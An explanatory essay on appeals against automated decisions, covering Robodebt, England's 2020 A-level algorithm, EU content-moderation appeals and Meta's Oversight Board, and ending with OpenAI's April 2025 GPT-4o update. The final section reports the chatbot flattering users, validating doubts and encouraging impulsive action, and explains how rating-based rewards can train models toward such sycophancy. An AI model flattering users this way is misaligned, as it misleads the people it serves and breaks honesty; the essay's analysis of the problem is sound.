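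Officials had long compared the two sets of records. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that a mismatch used to start an inquiry. A compliance officer would review the most likely cases of overpayment and often contact the recipient and the employer. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015 and went online in 2016, software divided a person's total pay evenly across the period it covered and treated the result as their real fortnightly income. If this implied an overpayment, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy. A recipient who didn't reply, or whose explanation the government rejected, got a debt plus a 10% "recovery fee".

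A hypothetical casual worker is on her employer's books all year but has shifts in only ten of the 26 fortnights. She earns A$1,950 in each of those ten and claims no benefit for them. In each of the other 16, she earns nothing and receives the full benefit of A$600. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight.

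| The 16 fortnights on benefit | Actual | With averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$300 |
| Benefit due in total | A$9,600 | A$4,800 |
| Benefit paid in total | A$9,600 | A$9,600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$4,800 |

Including the recovery fee, the government would demand A$5,280 from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Averaging moved some of her wages from fortnights when she claimed no benefit into fortnights when she did. The method gives the right answer for someone whose pay is the same all year. It works badly for casual workers and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on the scheme, points out on the blog Austaxpolicy.

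The government had good evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to a summary of the report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, though some of the differences may have been small. Also in 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits legislation, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with it. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, went ahead without a change in the law.

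### Hundreds of tribunal rulings

A recipient who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private, normally without anyone from the government present, and did not publish its decisions.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ordered the Department of Human Services to answer questions about the law and invited it to the hearing. According to Kyrou, the department did not attend, and its written submissions left two questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, and told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. The department's lawyers reviewed the ruling and found no grounds to appeal.

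Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, put the first figure at 424 in Parliament and said that in more than 500 cases the government's lawyers had never argued that any law supported the method (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

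When a recipient won, the tribunal set aside the debt or ordered a recalculation, but the decision settled only that person's case. Other tribunal members didn't have to follow it, and the department considered itself free to keep averaging everyone else's income because not every member had rejected the practice. The department would have found a Federal Court judgment on the law much harder to ignore.

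Whether a case led to such a judgment depended mainly on the department. Recipients who won had no reason to appeal, so the department could keep the question out of court by accepting each defeat. Meta likewise left its image-matching system unchanged after users repeatedly won appeals against its decisions.

The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out that even an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the matter public, because that tier usually publishes its decisions. The government seems to have understood this. Kyrou quotes advice from May 2018 against challenging one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

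The official in charge of appeals gave the royal commission a more innocent explanation, that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). That is about 33 decisions per employee per year, though the branch had other work. The volume doesn't explain much, because her branch had already picked out the rulings on Robodebt. In April and May 2017 she sent summaries of them to the department's chief counsel, and the May version included Carney's decision from March. The chief counsel accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues in such rulings.

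The 114 decisions in the department's favour show that tribunal members disagreed with each other, which was a reason to get a court to settle the question rather than follow whichever rulings suited the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided causing so much hardship if it had either heeded the tribunal or appealed.

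### The court cases of 2019

In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, sued in the Federal Court. Five days later the department recalculated her debt. The royal commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on averaging, and that it took similar steps when a second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

This time, the department could not avoid the question of whether the scheme was lawful by accepting individual defeats. To defend the Masterton case, it had to get proper legal advice. In March, draft advice from the government's solicitors said that Masterton had good prospects of winning and recommended asking a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. The department took five months to send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, and the responsible minister received it on 29 October.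 In the meantime, another barrister had advised that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. The court made its order in Amato's favour eight days later, so the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* is not quite right to suggest that a judgment ended the scheme. The lawsuits still deserve most of the credit, because they led to the legal advice that made the government stop. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

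### The cost and the compensation

Robodebt raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. Several people died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and the royal commission thought there were probably more such deaths than it knew of.

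The 545 tribunal decisions that dealt with averaging amount to fewer than one for every 1,400 debts. This ratio doesn't show how many people sought review, since others may have appealed on different grounds or stopped after an internal review. But it helps explain why the commission concluded that on a failure of this size, "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

Recipients brought a class action on the day the minister announced the end of averaging. They settled it in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers later challenged that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second one, which added A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people had registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), so the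 average is about A$3,800 each. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's first ruling.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-tier tribunal decisions and drawing senior officials' attention to them. A new tribunal with similar rules replaced the old one in 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, it can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases.

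Kyrou, a judge and the tribunal's president, argues that under these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by the senior panel by offering to settle. Carney thinks the reforms restore adequate remedies for individuals but do too little to prevent harm from automated systems as a whole. This seems right, because the new tribunal still depends on people bringing cases and on ministers responding to its reports.

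### How the English grading model worked

A-levels are the exams that most English school-leavers take at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent the exam boards their judgement of the grade each pupil would probably have got in each subject and the pupil's rank in the class.

Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the teachers' grades to be generous, and ministers had asked it to keep results broadly in line with earlier years. For most classes, the model therefore used only the teachers' rankings of students, not their grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned them in rank order.

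For each grade, the share of the class due to receive it was roughly

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject over the previous three years. The term q is the share expected to get it in this year's class, given the pupils' earlier exam results and the national pattern, and p is the share expected on the same basis in the school's past classes. The term r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

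If 10% of a school's past maths pupils got the top grade, q is 12%, p is 8% and r is 0.75, then P is 13%, or 2.6 pupils in a class of 20. The two or three pupils at the top of the ranking would get the top grade, even if the teachers had proposed it for six. If nobody at the school had got the top grade in three years and this year's class looked like the earlier ones, P would be zero, and even an outstanding pupil would have almost no chance of the top grade.

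The formula is unreliable for small classes, because a single pupil makes up a fifth of a class of five. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, a mixture of teachers' grades and the formula for classes of up to about 15, and the formula alone for larger ones. This was statistically sensible, but only pupils in small classes kept the full benefit of their teachers' generous grading. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with about two points in state comprehensives.

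### Four days in August

Pupils got their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's figures, 39.1% of A-level grades in England, about 280,000, were lower than the teachers had proposed. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.5% of all grades were lower by two or more. Only about 2% were higher.

The teachers' grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or above, compared with 25% in 2019, so many of them must have been too high, and the 39.1% isn't an error rate. But the model couldn't identify which grades were too high. It corrected the national total by lowering particular pupils' grades, partly based on how earlier pupils at their school had done.

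An appeal could do little about this. Pupils had to appeal through their school, which could argue that someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake, but couldn't argue that a pupil deserved a better grade or challenge the ranking or the model. Just before results day, the government promised that pupils could also appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the criteria on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

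Pupils protested in London and elsewhere, some outside the education ministry, and lawyers prepared legal challenges. Families complained to their local MPs from the governing party. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and each pupil received the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The same decision applied to GCSEs, the exams normally taken at 16, whose results were due three days later.

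The government thus corrected hundreds of thousands of grades without deciding individual appeals. The model had done roughly what ministers asked for, which was to keep national results steady in a year without exams, so it was unfair of Boris Johnson, the prime minister, to later blame a "mutant algorithm".

### Why one took days and the other took years

Australia stopped using income averaging two years and eight months after Carney's ruling, and more than four years after the scheme began. England took four days to withdraw its exam-grading algorithm. The difference has at least four plausible explanations.

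Robodebt continued for years despite public criticism. By early 2017 journalists, welfare organisations and a trade union were attacking the scheme. Ministers defended it, and the government gave the media information about recipients who had complained. The Department of Human Services added a manual step before a debt could be calculated by averaging, but it kept the faulty method and used it for between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

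The complaints also led to an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who reviews the conduct of government agencies. The two departments misled the Ombudsman's office about whether the scheme was lawful, then cited the Ombudsman's report in their defence. So the public could learn about the hardship in 2017, but not that the government's lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality in 2014 or that the tribunal was ruling against it. Publishing those rulings might have ended Robodebt sooner. In England, everyone could read on results day how the model worked and what share of grades it had lowered.

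The pupils could also see that they had a problem in common, which probably makes protest easier. They got their results on the same morning, often in the same building, and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Someone who received a Robodebt letter got it alone, about their own earnings, and might reasonably have wondered whether they had made a mistake. Many also felt ashamed of being accused of cheating the welfare system. In the pilot programme, about 60% of recipients did not respond. The #NotMyDebt campaign brought people together and helped make the scheme notorious in 2017, but it didn't stop the scheme.

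In the Robodebt case, the best-supported explanation for the withdrawal is the prospect of a binding ruling. The department ignored hundreds of unfavourable decisions that each bound it in only one case. It stopped averaging within months of being told that it would probably lose in a court whose judgment would apply to the whole scheme. But the English reversal shows that a government can withdraw an algorithm without a ruling. No judge had considered Ofqual's model, though lawyers' threats to sue may have added to the pressure.

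It is less clear how the costs of withdrawing the two algorithms compare. Robodebt was supposed to save A$4.77 billion, and ministers had built those savings into their budgets. Stopping it meant giving up the expected savings, repaying people and admitting that the government had broken the law, and the repayment bill grew with every new debt. But according to the commission, the scheme saved only about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. An official who had known this in 2017 would have had a strong financial reason to stop the scheme.

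England already had replacement grades, because teachers had submitted them months earlier. Using them cost the government little money directly, but it inflated that year's results, and universities had to find room for many more students who had met their offers. It also disadvantaged pupils whose teachers had graded strictly. But delay would have done serious harm, because universities were filling their places that same week. Under Robodebt, a welfare recipient could lose just as much as a pupil, but no national deadline forced ministers to deal with the problem.

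England also had a precedent to follow, which Robodebt lacked. Scotland had used a similar approach, lowered about 125,000 grades on 4 August and reversed the reductions a week later, so it was awkward for ministers in London to insist that they could not do the same. The pupils' parents were also a large and varied group of voters, whereas Australian ministers had spent years promising to be tough on welfare recipients.

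The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The threat of a binding judgment is the best-supported explanation for the end of Robodebt, given how the Australian government's behaviour changed in 2019. In England, the deadline, the protests and the ready-made alternative all favoured withdrawal during the same four days, so their effects are hard to separate.

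## Appeals against automated content moderation in Europe and at Meta

In the two years to February 2026, people in the EU appealed 165 million decisions by online platforms about their posts and accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024.

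A successful appeal usually restores one post or account without changing the moderation software. The clearest examples of appeals that led to software changes come from the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its decisions.

### How software removes a post

Platforms rely heavily on two kinds of tool. One is the classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule, based on earlier posts that human reviewers have labelled. The platform then chooses thresholds, so it might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human, and leave the rest alone. Lowering the removal threshold catches more violations but also removes more posts that break no rule.

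A classifier's precision is the share of the posts it flags that break the rules, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, collected the precision and recall figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall. At 96% precision, four million of every 100 million removals are mistakes.

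Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, although by its own account the software missed almost half of the violations. Accuracy is a poor measure of moderation because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them and wrongly flag about 22 others, so it would classify about 99.95% of all posts correctly.

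An image-matching bank stores digital fingerprints of pictures that the platform has decided to ban. Software calculates the fingerprint of each upload and acts on close matches, so reviewers don't have to judge the same picture thousands of times. But one wrong entry can make the software remove every copy of an innocent picture, including copies people posted long before.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review

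The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people three levels of protection against a wrong decision.

Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must cite the law or term of service that the post broke, disclose any use of automation, and tell the user how to object.

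Under Article 20, large platforms must let users complain to them free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't leave the outcome entirely to software. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

Article 21 lets both groups take the dispute to an outside body. A national regulator certifies these bodies after checking, among other things, that they are independent and have the right expertise, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. People don't have to complain to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

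The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. The outside bodies therefore mostly judge whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. A user who thinks the rule itself is unreasonable will get little help from them, much like the SCHUFA customer whose savings don't count toward the new credit score.

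Eleven certified bodies were operating by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues think this is a mistake. They point to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which influenced the law. In a game that imitated content moderation, outside review made the platforms' decisions more accurate. But the outside decisions were binding, complainants paid a significant fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform paid for the review only when it lost.

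The EU adopted neither condition. Lawmakers made the bodies' decisions non-binding because they feared creating a private court system. They allowed the bodies to charge users a small fee, but competition for users has driven it to zero. Hungary's body stopped charging its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues have a point that a platform that pays in every case saves no money when its decision was right. But they write from experience with an industry partnership whose working group consists of platforms, which have an interest in users paying. A fee would discourage weak complaints, but very few people use the outside bodies even when they are free.

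### How often platforms reverse themselves

Since February 2026 the largest platforms have published their figures in a common format. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, adds up the reports for the second half of 2025. Of 45.3 million internal complaints with a known outcome, 17.7 million led platforms to reverse their decisions wholly or partly. This rate of 39.1% is well above the Commission's 30%.

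Part of the gap may come from the choice of denominator. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so Maynard left them out of the rate. If they are included as complaints that Google did not reverse, the rate falls to 28%. The Commission's figure also covers a longer period. Neither total describes a typical platform, because the rates vary so much:

| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints | Reversed |
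| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

SHEIN and YouTube receive very different complaints, such as a shop supplying a missing product document and a teenager disputing a ruling on nudity, so SHEIN's 93.5% doesn't mean it is nine times as careless as YouTube. YouTube also reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than one for every five complaints it received. The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. YouTube accounted for nearly all such suspensions across the large platforms, so it is probably either much stricter than the others or counting something different.

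Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but the people who appeal are unrepresentative here, as they are in Medicare. TikTok's figures show how hard it is to infer an error rate from reversals. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that about 2.4% of its automated removals were mistakes. It also reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.8% of the 259 million moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative. An error rate of 2.4% would not have produced that many reversals even if users had appealed every mistake. Some of the complaints may have concerned other kinds of decision, TikTok's reviewers may be generous on appeal, or the software may be less precise than TikTok reports.

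TikTok's 15.4 million complaints equal about 6% of those 259 million actions, which gives a rough measure of uptake. Platforms must also send each statement of reasons to a public EU database, but TikTok filed only 169 million there for the same six months, which would put the share at about 9%. Either way, the great majority of people who lose a post don't complain, although complaining is free.

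### How much of the moderation was automated

No reliable figure exists for the share of decisions that software made alone. Platforms describe their use of automation in the public database and in their own reports, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the two descriptions often differ.

- TikTok labelled 91% of its database entries as fully automated.
- Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs that way, while reporting extensive automated moderation elsewhere.
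- Pinterest described 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the database, but reported very high levels of full automation in its own report.
- X labelled almost all its entries as involving no automation, although it acted on them nearly instantly.

The eight platforms filed 630 million entries for those six months, and TikTok's fully automated ones alone come to about 154 million, or 24% of the total. If TikTok's labels are right, software made at least that share of the recorded decisions without a human. The real share could be far higher, depending mainly on what Meta and Pinterest mean by "automated".

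Even a reliable overall reversal rate wouldn't show whether software makes more mistakes than people. To show that, platforms would have to publish separate reversal rates for automated and human decisions, ideally with an audit of posts whose owners never appealed.

### Appeals Centre Europe and its default decisions

Users take very few disputes to outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms had decided against the user. One reason may be that users don't know these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, criticises all the platforms in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* for not telling users about them clearly enough. TikTok promised improvements by the end of 2025, but the Centre had heard nothing more when it published the report.

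In those 12 months the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The others fell outside its scope or lacked information. It made 10,285 decisions:

- In 1,714 cases (17%) it looked at the content and overturned the platform's decision.
- In 1,193 cases (12%) it looked at the content and agreed with the platform.
- In 7,378 cases (72%) the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default.

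Appeals Centre Europe therefore found against the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Users won 88% of cases if default decisions are included. Maynard counts decisions by all outside bodies, finds that platforms lost 85.5% of decided disputes, and treats this as a heavy defeat on review. But if the other bodies issue default decisions as often as the Centre does, most of those losses don't show whether the moderation was right.

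The 59% combines very different kinds of dispute:

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform left a reported post up | about 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform removed the user's post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Most of the reviewed cases are therefore complaints that a platform removed too little. The Centre can often decide these without the platform's help, because the post is still online and the user can send a link. Campaign groups with experience of hate speech also filed many of these complaints. Three such groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. One of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its disputes, mostly over Slovak-language hate speech that automated filters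 had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. These results are useful evidence of weak moderation in a small language, but they are little evidence of how likely an ordinary user is to win.

People who lost an account were in the worst position. They filed the largest share of eligible disputes (44%) and had the most to lose, since a ban can cut someone off from friends, photographs and customers. The Centre asked platforms for the last post that led to each suspension. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent the user's profile description instead.

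In the Uber case, the court also counted missing evidence against the company, but its ruling was binding. A platform loses very little from a default decision by the Centre, because it pays for the review anyway and can ignore the result. Losing by default may even benefit the platform, since nobody outside the company then examines the ban.

More recent figures show more disputes and the same problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, a period that overlaps with the earlier one by six months. The Centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. It began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025 and ruled against platforms in 80% of the early ones, so a change in the mix of cases may explain some of the increase in the overturn rate. Google supplied two of the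 more than 850 pieces of content the Centre requested.

### Winning without being reinstated

A user who wins at an outside body still needs the platform to act. User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has the most detailed figures on how often platforms do so. They appear in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), an article User Rights wrote with Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. The article reports that platforms ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases in 2025. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

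Besides rulings the platform lost, these percentages count cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change, and cases in which the platform corrected itself early on. Meta therefore probably accepted fewer than 13% of the rulings it lost. For someone deciding whether to file, a more useful measure is how often complainants got what they wanted. That happened in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

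User Rights and Tremau both benefit if more people and platforms take the system seriously, so their case for its value deserves some caution, though it is less clear what they would gain by understating Meta's compliance. An earlier compliance figure from Appeals Centre Europe is much higher. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that by the end of August 2025 Meta had implemented around half of the Centre's decisions "in cases where Meta provided a response". This excludes the decisions Meta didn't respond to. If Meta had replied to a quarter of all decisions and implemented half of those, it would have implemented one in eight overall, which is close to the User Rights figure.

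Platforms that don't act on a decision may disagree with it. A default decision also gives them no argument about the post or account, and so no reason to change their minds. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms keep moderation records in separate systems and have trouble tracing a decision from start to finish. That might explain some of the missing content, but it can't explain why a platform would leave up a post after receiving a reasoned decision about it. In March 2026 a media organisation disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a news video about the war in Ukraine that had a fake AI voiceover. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against TikTok, but the video was still online in mid-April.

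Some users get their posts back. A Czech photographer disputed Meta's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred. The Centre agreed with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, about three months after the dispute began. Filing a dispute can also lead a platform to reverse its decision before anyone rules on the case. At User Rights, this happened in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. For many users, the main benefit of going to an outside body may be that someone at the platform reviews the decision again.

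The Commission has so far dealt with these problems mainly through discussion. An external study it commissioned, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists sharing case information and implementing decisions among five areas of difficulty. The Commission has been firmer about internal complaints. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), and on 30 November 2026 it made a set of the company's commitments legally binding.

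Within four months, Meta must let people explain their appeals in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026)). This should improve reviews, since a reviewer who sees only the post may miss the same context the software missed. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), objects that unjustified account bans remain an unsolved problem. Appeals Centre Europe's caseload suggests that this is the problem users most want solved.

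### The breast-cancer posts

Unlike the European bodies, Meta's Oversight Board chooses a small number of cases from anywhere in the world and uses them to examine Meta's rules and systems. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post in each case. The Board can also recommend wider changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

One of the Board's first cases began in October 2020, when a user in Brazil posted pictures on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Meta's software removed the post for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity for this purpose. Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case but before it ruled. The Board continued with the case anyway, and in January 2021 it recommended that Meta improve how its software reads text on images.

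In July 2021, Meta made the detector better at recognising breast cancer context from text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that in one 30-day period in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

This is a good example of an objection leading to a system change. Meta credits the Board, and the change came within six months and addressed the fault the Board had identified. If that month was typical, the change affects about 30,000 posts a year, most of them presumably by people who have never heard of the case. However, the monthly figure of 2,500 comes from Meta, and reviewers may still have removed some of those posts.

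The change did not solve the problem. In May 2025 the Board published decisions on another 15 posts about breast cancer that Meta had wrongly removed from Facebook and Instagram. The posts included drawings of symptoms, photographs of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal accounts of treatment. According to Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), the company reinstated all 15 after the Board brought them to its attention. Users normally have to appeal to Meta before going to the Board, so Meta probably had an earlier chance to correct these mistakes.

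The 15 posts show that Meta's ordinary appeals were still missing a type of error that the company had known about for more than four years. They don't show that the new detector failed, because the Board picked posts that Meta had handled wrongly, and Meta may have handled thousands of similar posts correctly. A detector that looks for text would also be less useful for a photograph of a scar with no writing on it.

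### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, after an employee had mistakenly added the picture to a bank of images that Meta's software finds and removes. The software also removed other people's copies. The Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed against these removals and 98% had succeeded. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, which published its decision in September 2022.

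So about 210 people got their posts back while the software kept removing the same picture from others. Each successful appeal settled only one case, as did each tribunal ruling against Robodebt.

Meta had unusually strong evidence that the entry was wrong. Appeals against an entry in an image-matching bank all concern the same picture, so the usual doubt about whether appealed cases are typical hardly applies. Captions can matter, since someone could share the cartoon to celebrate police violence, but a 98% reversal rate leaves little doubt that the picture itself did not deserve a ban.

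The fix would also have taken little work. Meta's software could have counted successful appeals for each entry in the bank and sent any entry with, say, five reversals to a human reviewer. That would have caught the cartoon after a handful of appeals. The Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess banked images whose removal leads to many appeals and many reversals. Classifiers are harder to correct this way, because each appeal concerns a different post and engineers have to work out what the mistakes have in common.

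### How much the Board's recommendations change

Supporters of the Board often say that Meta has implemented about 75% of its recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), so 75% would be about 245 changes. That would be an impressive record for advice that Meta is free to ignore, and far better than its response to the European bodies.

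The 75% is a generous count, though, because it generally includes recommendations that Meta has carried out only in part or reported progress on. It also gives the same weight to rewording a rule as to retraining a classifier. The Board depends largely on what Meta tells it about changes inside the software. And a recommendation can count as implemented while the problem continues, as the 15 breast-cancer posts show.

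Where Meta publishes results, they are better evidence than the number of recommendations. Besides the breast-cancer detector, one published result is that Meta now tells more users when it has removed their posts after a government complaint, according to Turner, who writes for the company. Over one year, the rate of these notifications rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The notifications should make it easier to appeal, even if no moderation decision changes.

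Critics of the Board object that Meta funds it and limits what it may review. The Board took on its first case about Meta's approach to disabling accounts only in the second half of 2025, about five years after it started work. Meta also made the largest recent changes to its moderation without a recommendation from the Board, when it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. Decisions like these don't affect the 75% figure, because the Board had made no recommendation for Meta to reject. In April 2025 the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily. Community Notes, a system of user-written corrections, replaced fact-checking in the United States, and Meta later asked the Board for advice on expanding it to other countries.

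## ChatGPT and GPT-4o: ratings, complaints and two reversals

When Meta's software removes a post, the user can appeal that decision. Someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has no decision to appeal, but can press a thumbs-down button under the answer, complain in public or cancel a subscription. OpenAI twice reversed itself after public complaints in 2025. In April, users objected that an update to GPT-4o, the language model that ran ChatGPT at the time, had made it flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying users after protests. Ratings helped much less, and OpenAI believes they contributed to the flattery.

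### What happens to a thumbs-down

A developer can store each rating with the answer it refers to and later use a sample of rated answers to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's language model generates answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

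A user who rates an answer gets no reply, and possibly nobody reads the conversation, so a rating barely counts as a way to object. It also gives much less information than a flaw report, because a thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, rude or too long.

An invented example shows how approval can outweigh objections. Two versions of a chatbot each answer 100 people who ask about a weak business plan, and everyone rates the answer, with a thumbs-up counting as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. The flattering version praises the plan and gets 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an average of 0.6. The candid version points out the plan's flaws and gets 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, an average of 0.2. If one more person rated the flattering version thumbs-down, its average would fall only to 0.58. It would take 34 extra thumbs-down in total to bring its average below the candid version's.

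Suppose the developer also has a main reward signal, based on accuracy, that gives the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. Which version wins then depends on how much weight the developer gives the ratings:

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Once the ratings make up more than a third of the total, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though no user has changed their mind. The 20 objectors may be the only people in the group who know much about business. Some of the 80 may come to agree with them after a bank rejects the plan, but by then they have already rated the answer.

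It isn't clear how many people use the button. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the April episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but neither that account nor the longer one gives the number who rated answers. If one user in 1,000 rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week, more than the appeals Medicare Advantage insurers received in all of 2024. Ratings can therefore have a large effect on a model even if only a tiny share of users give them.

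### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users extravagantly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

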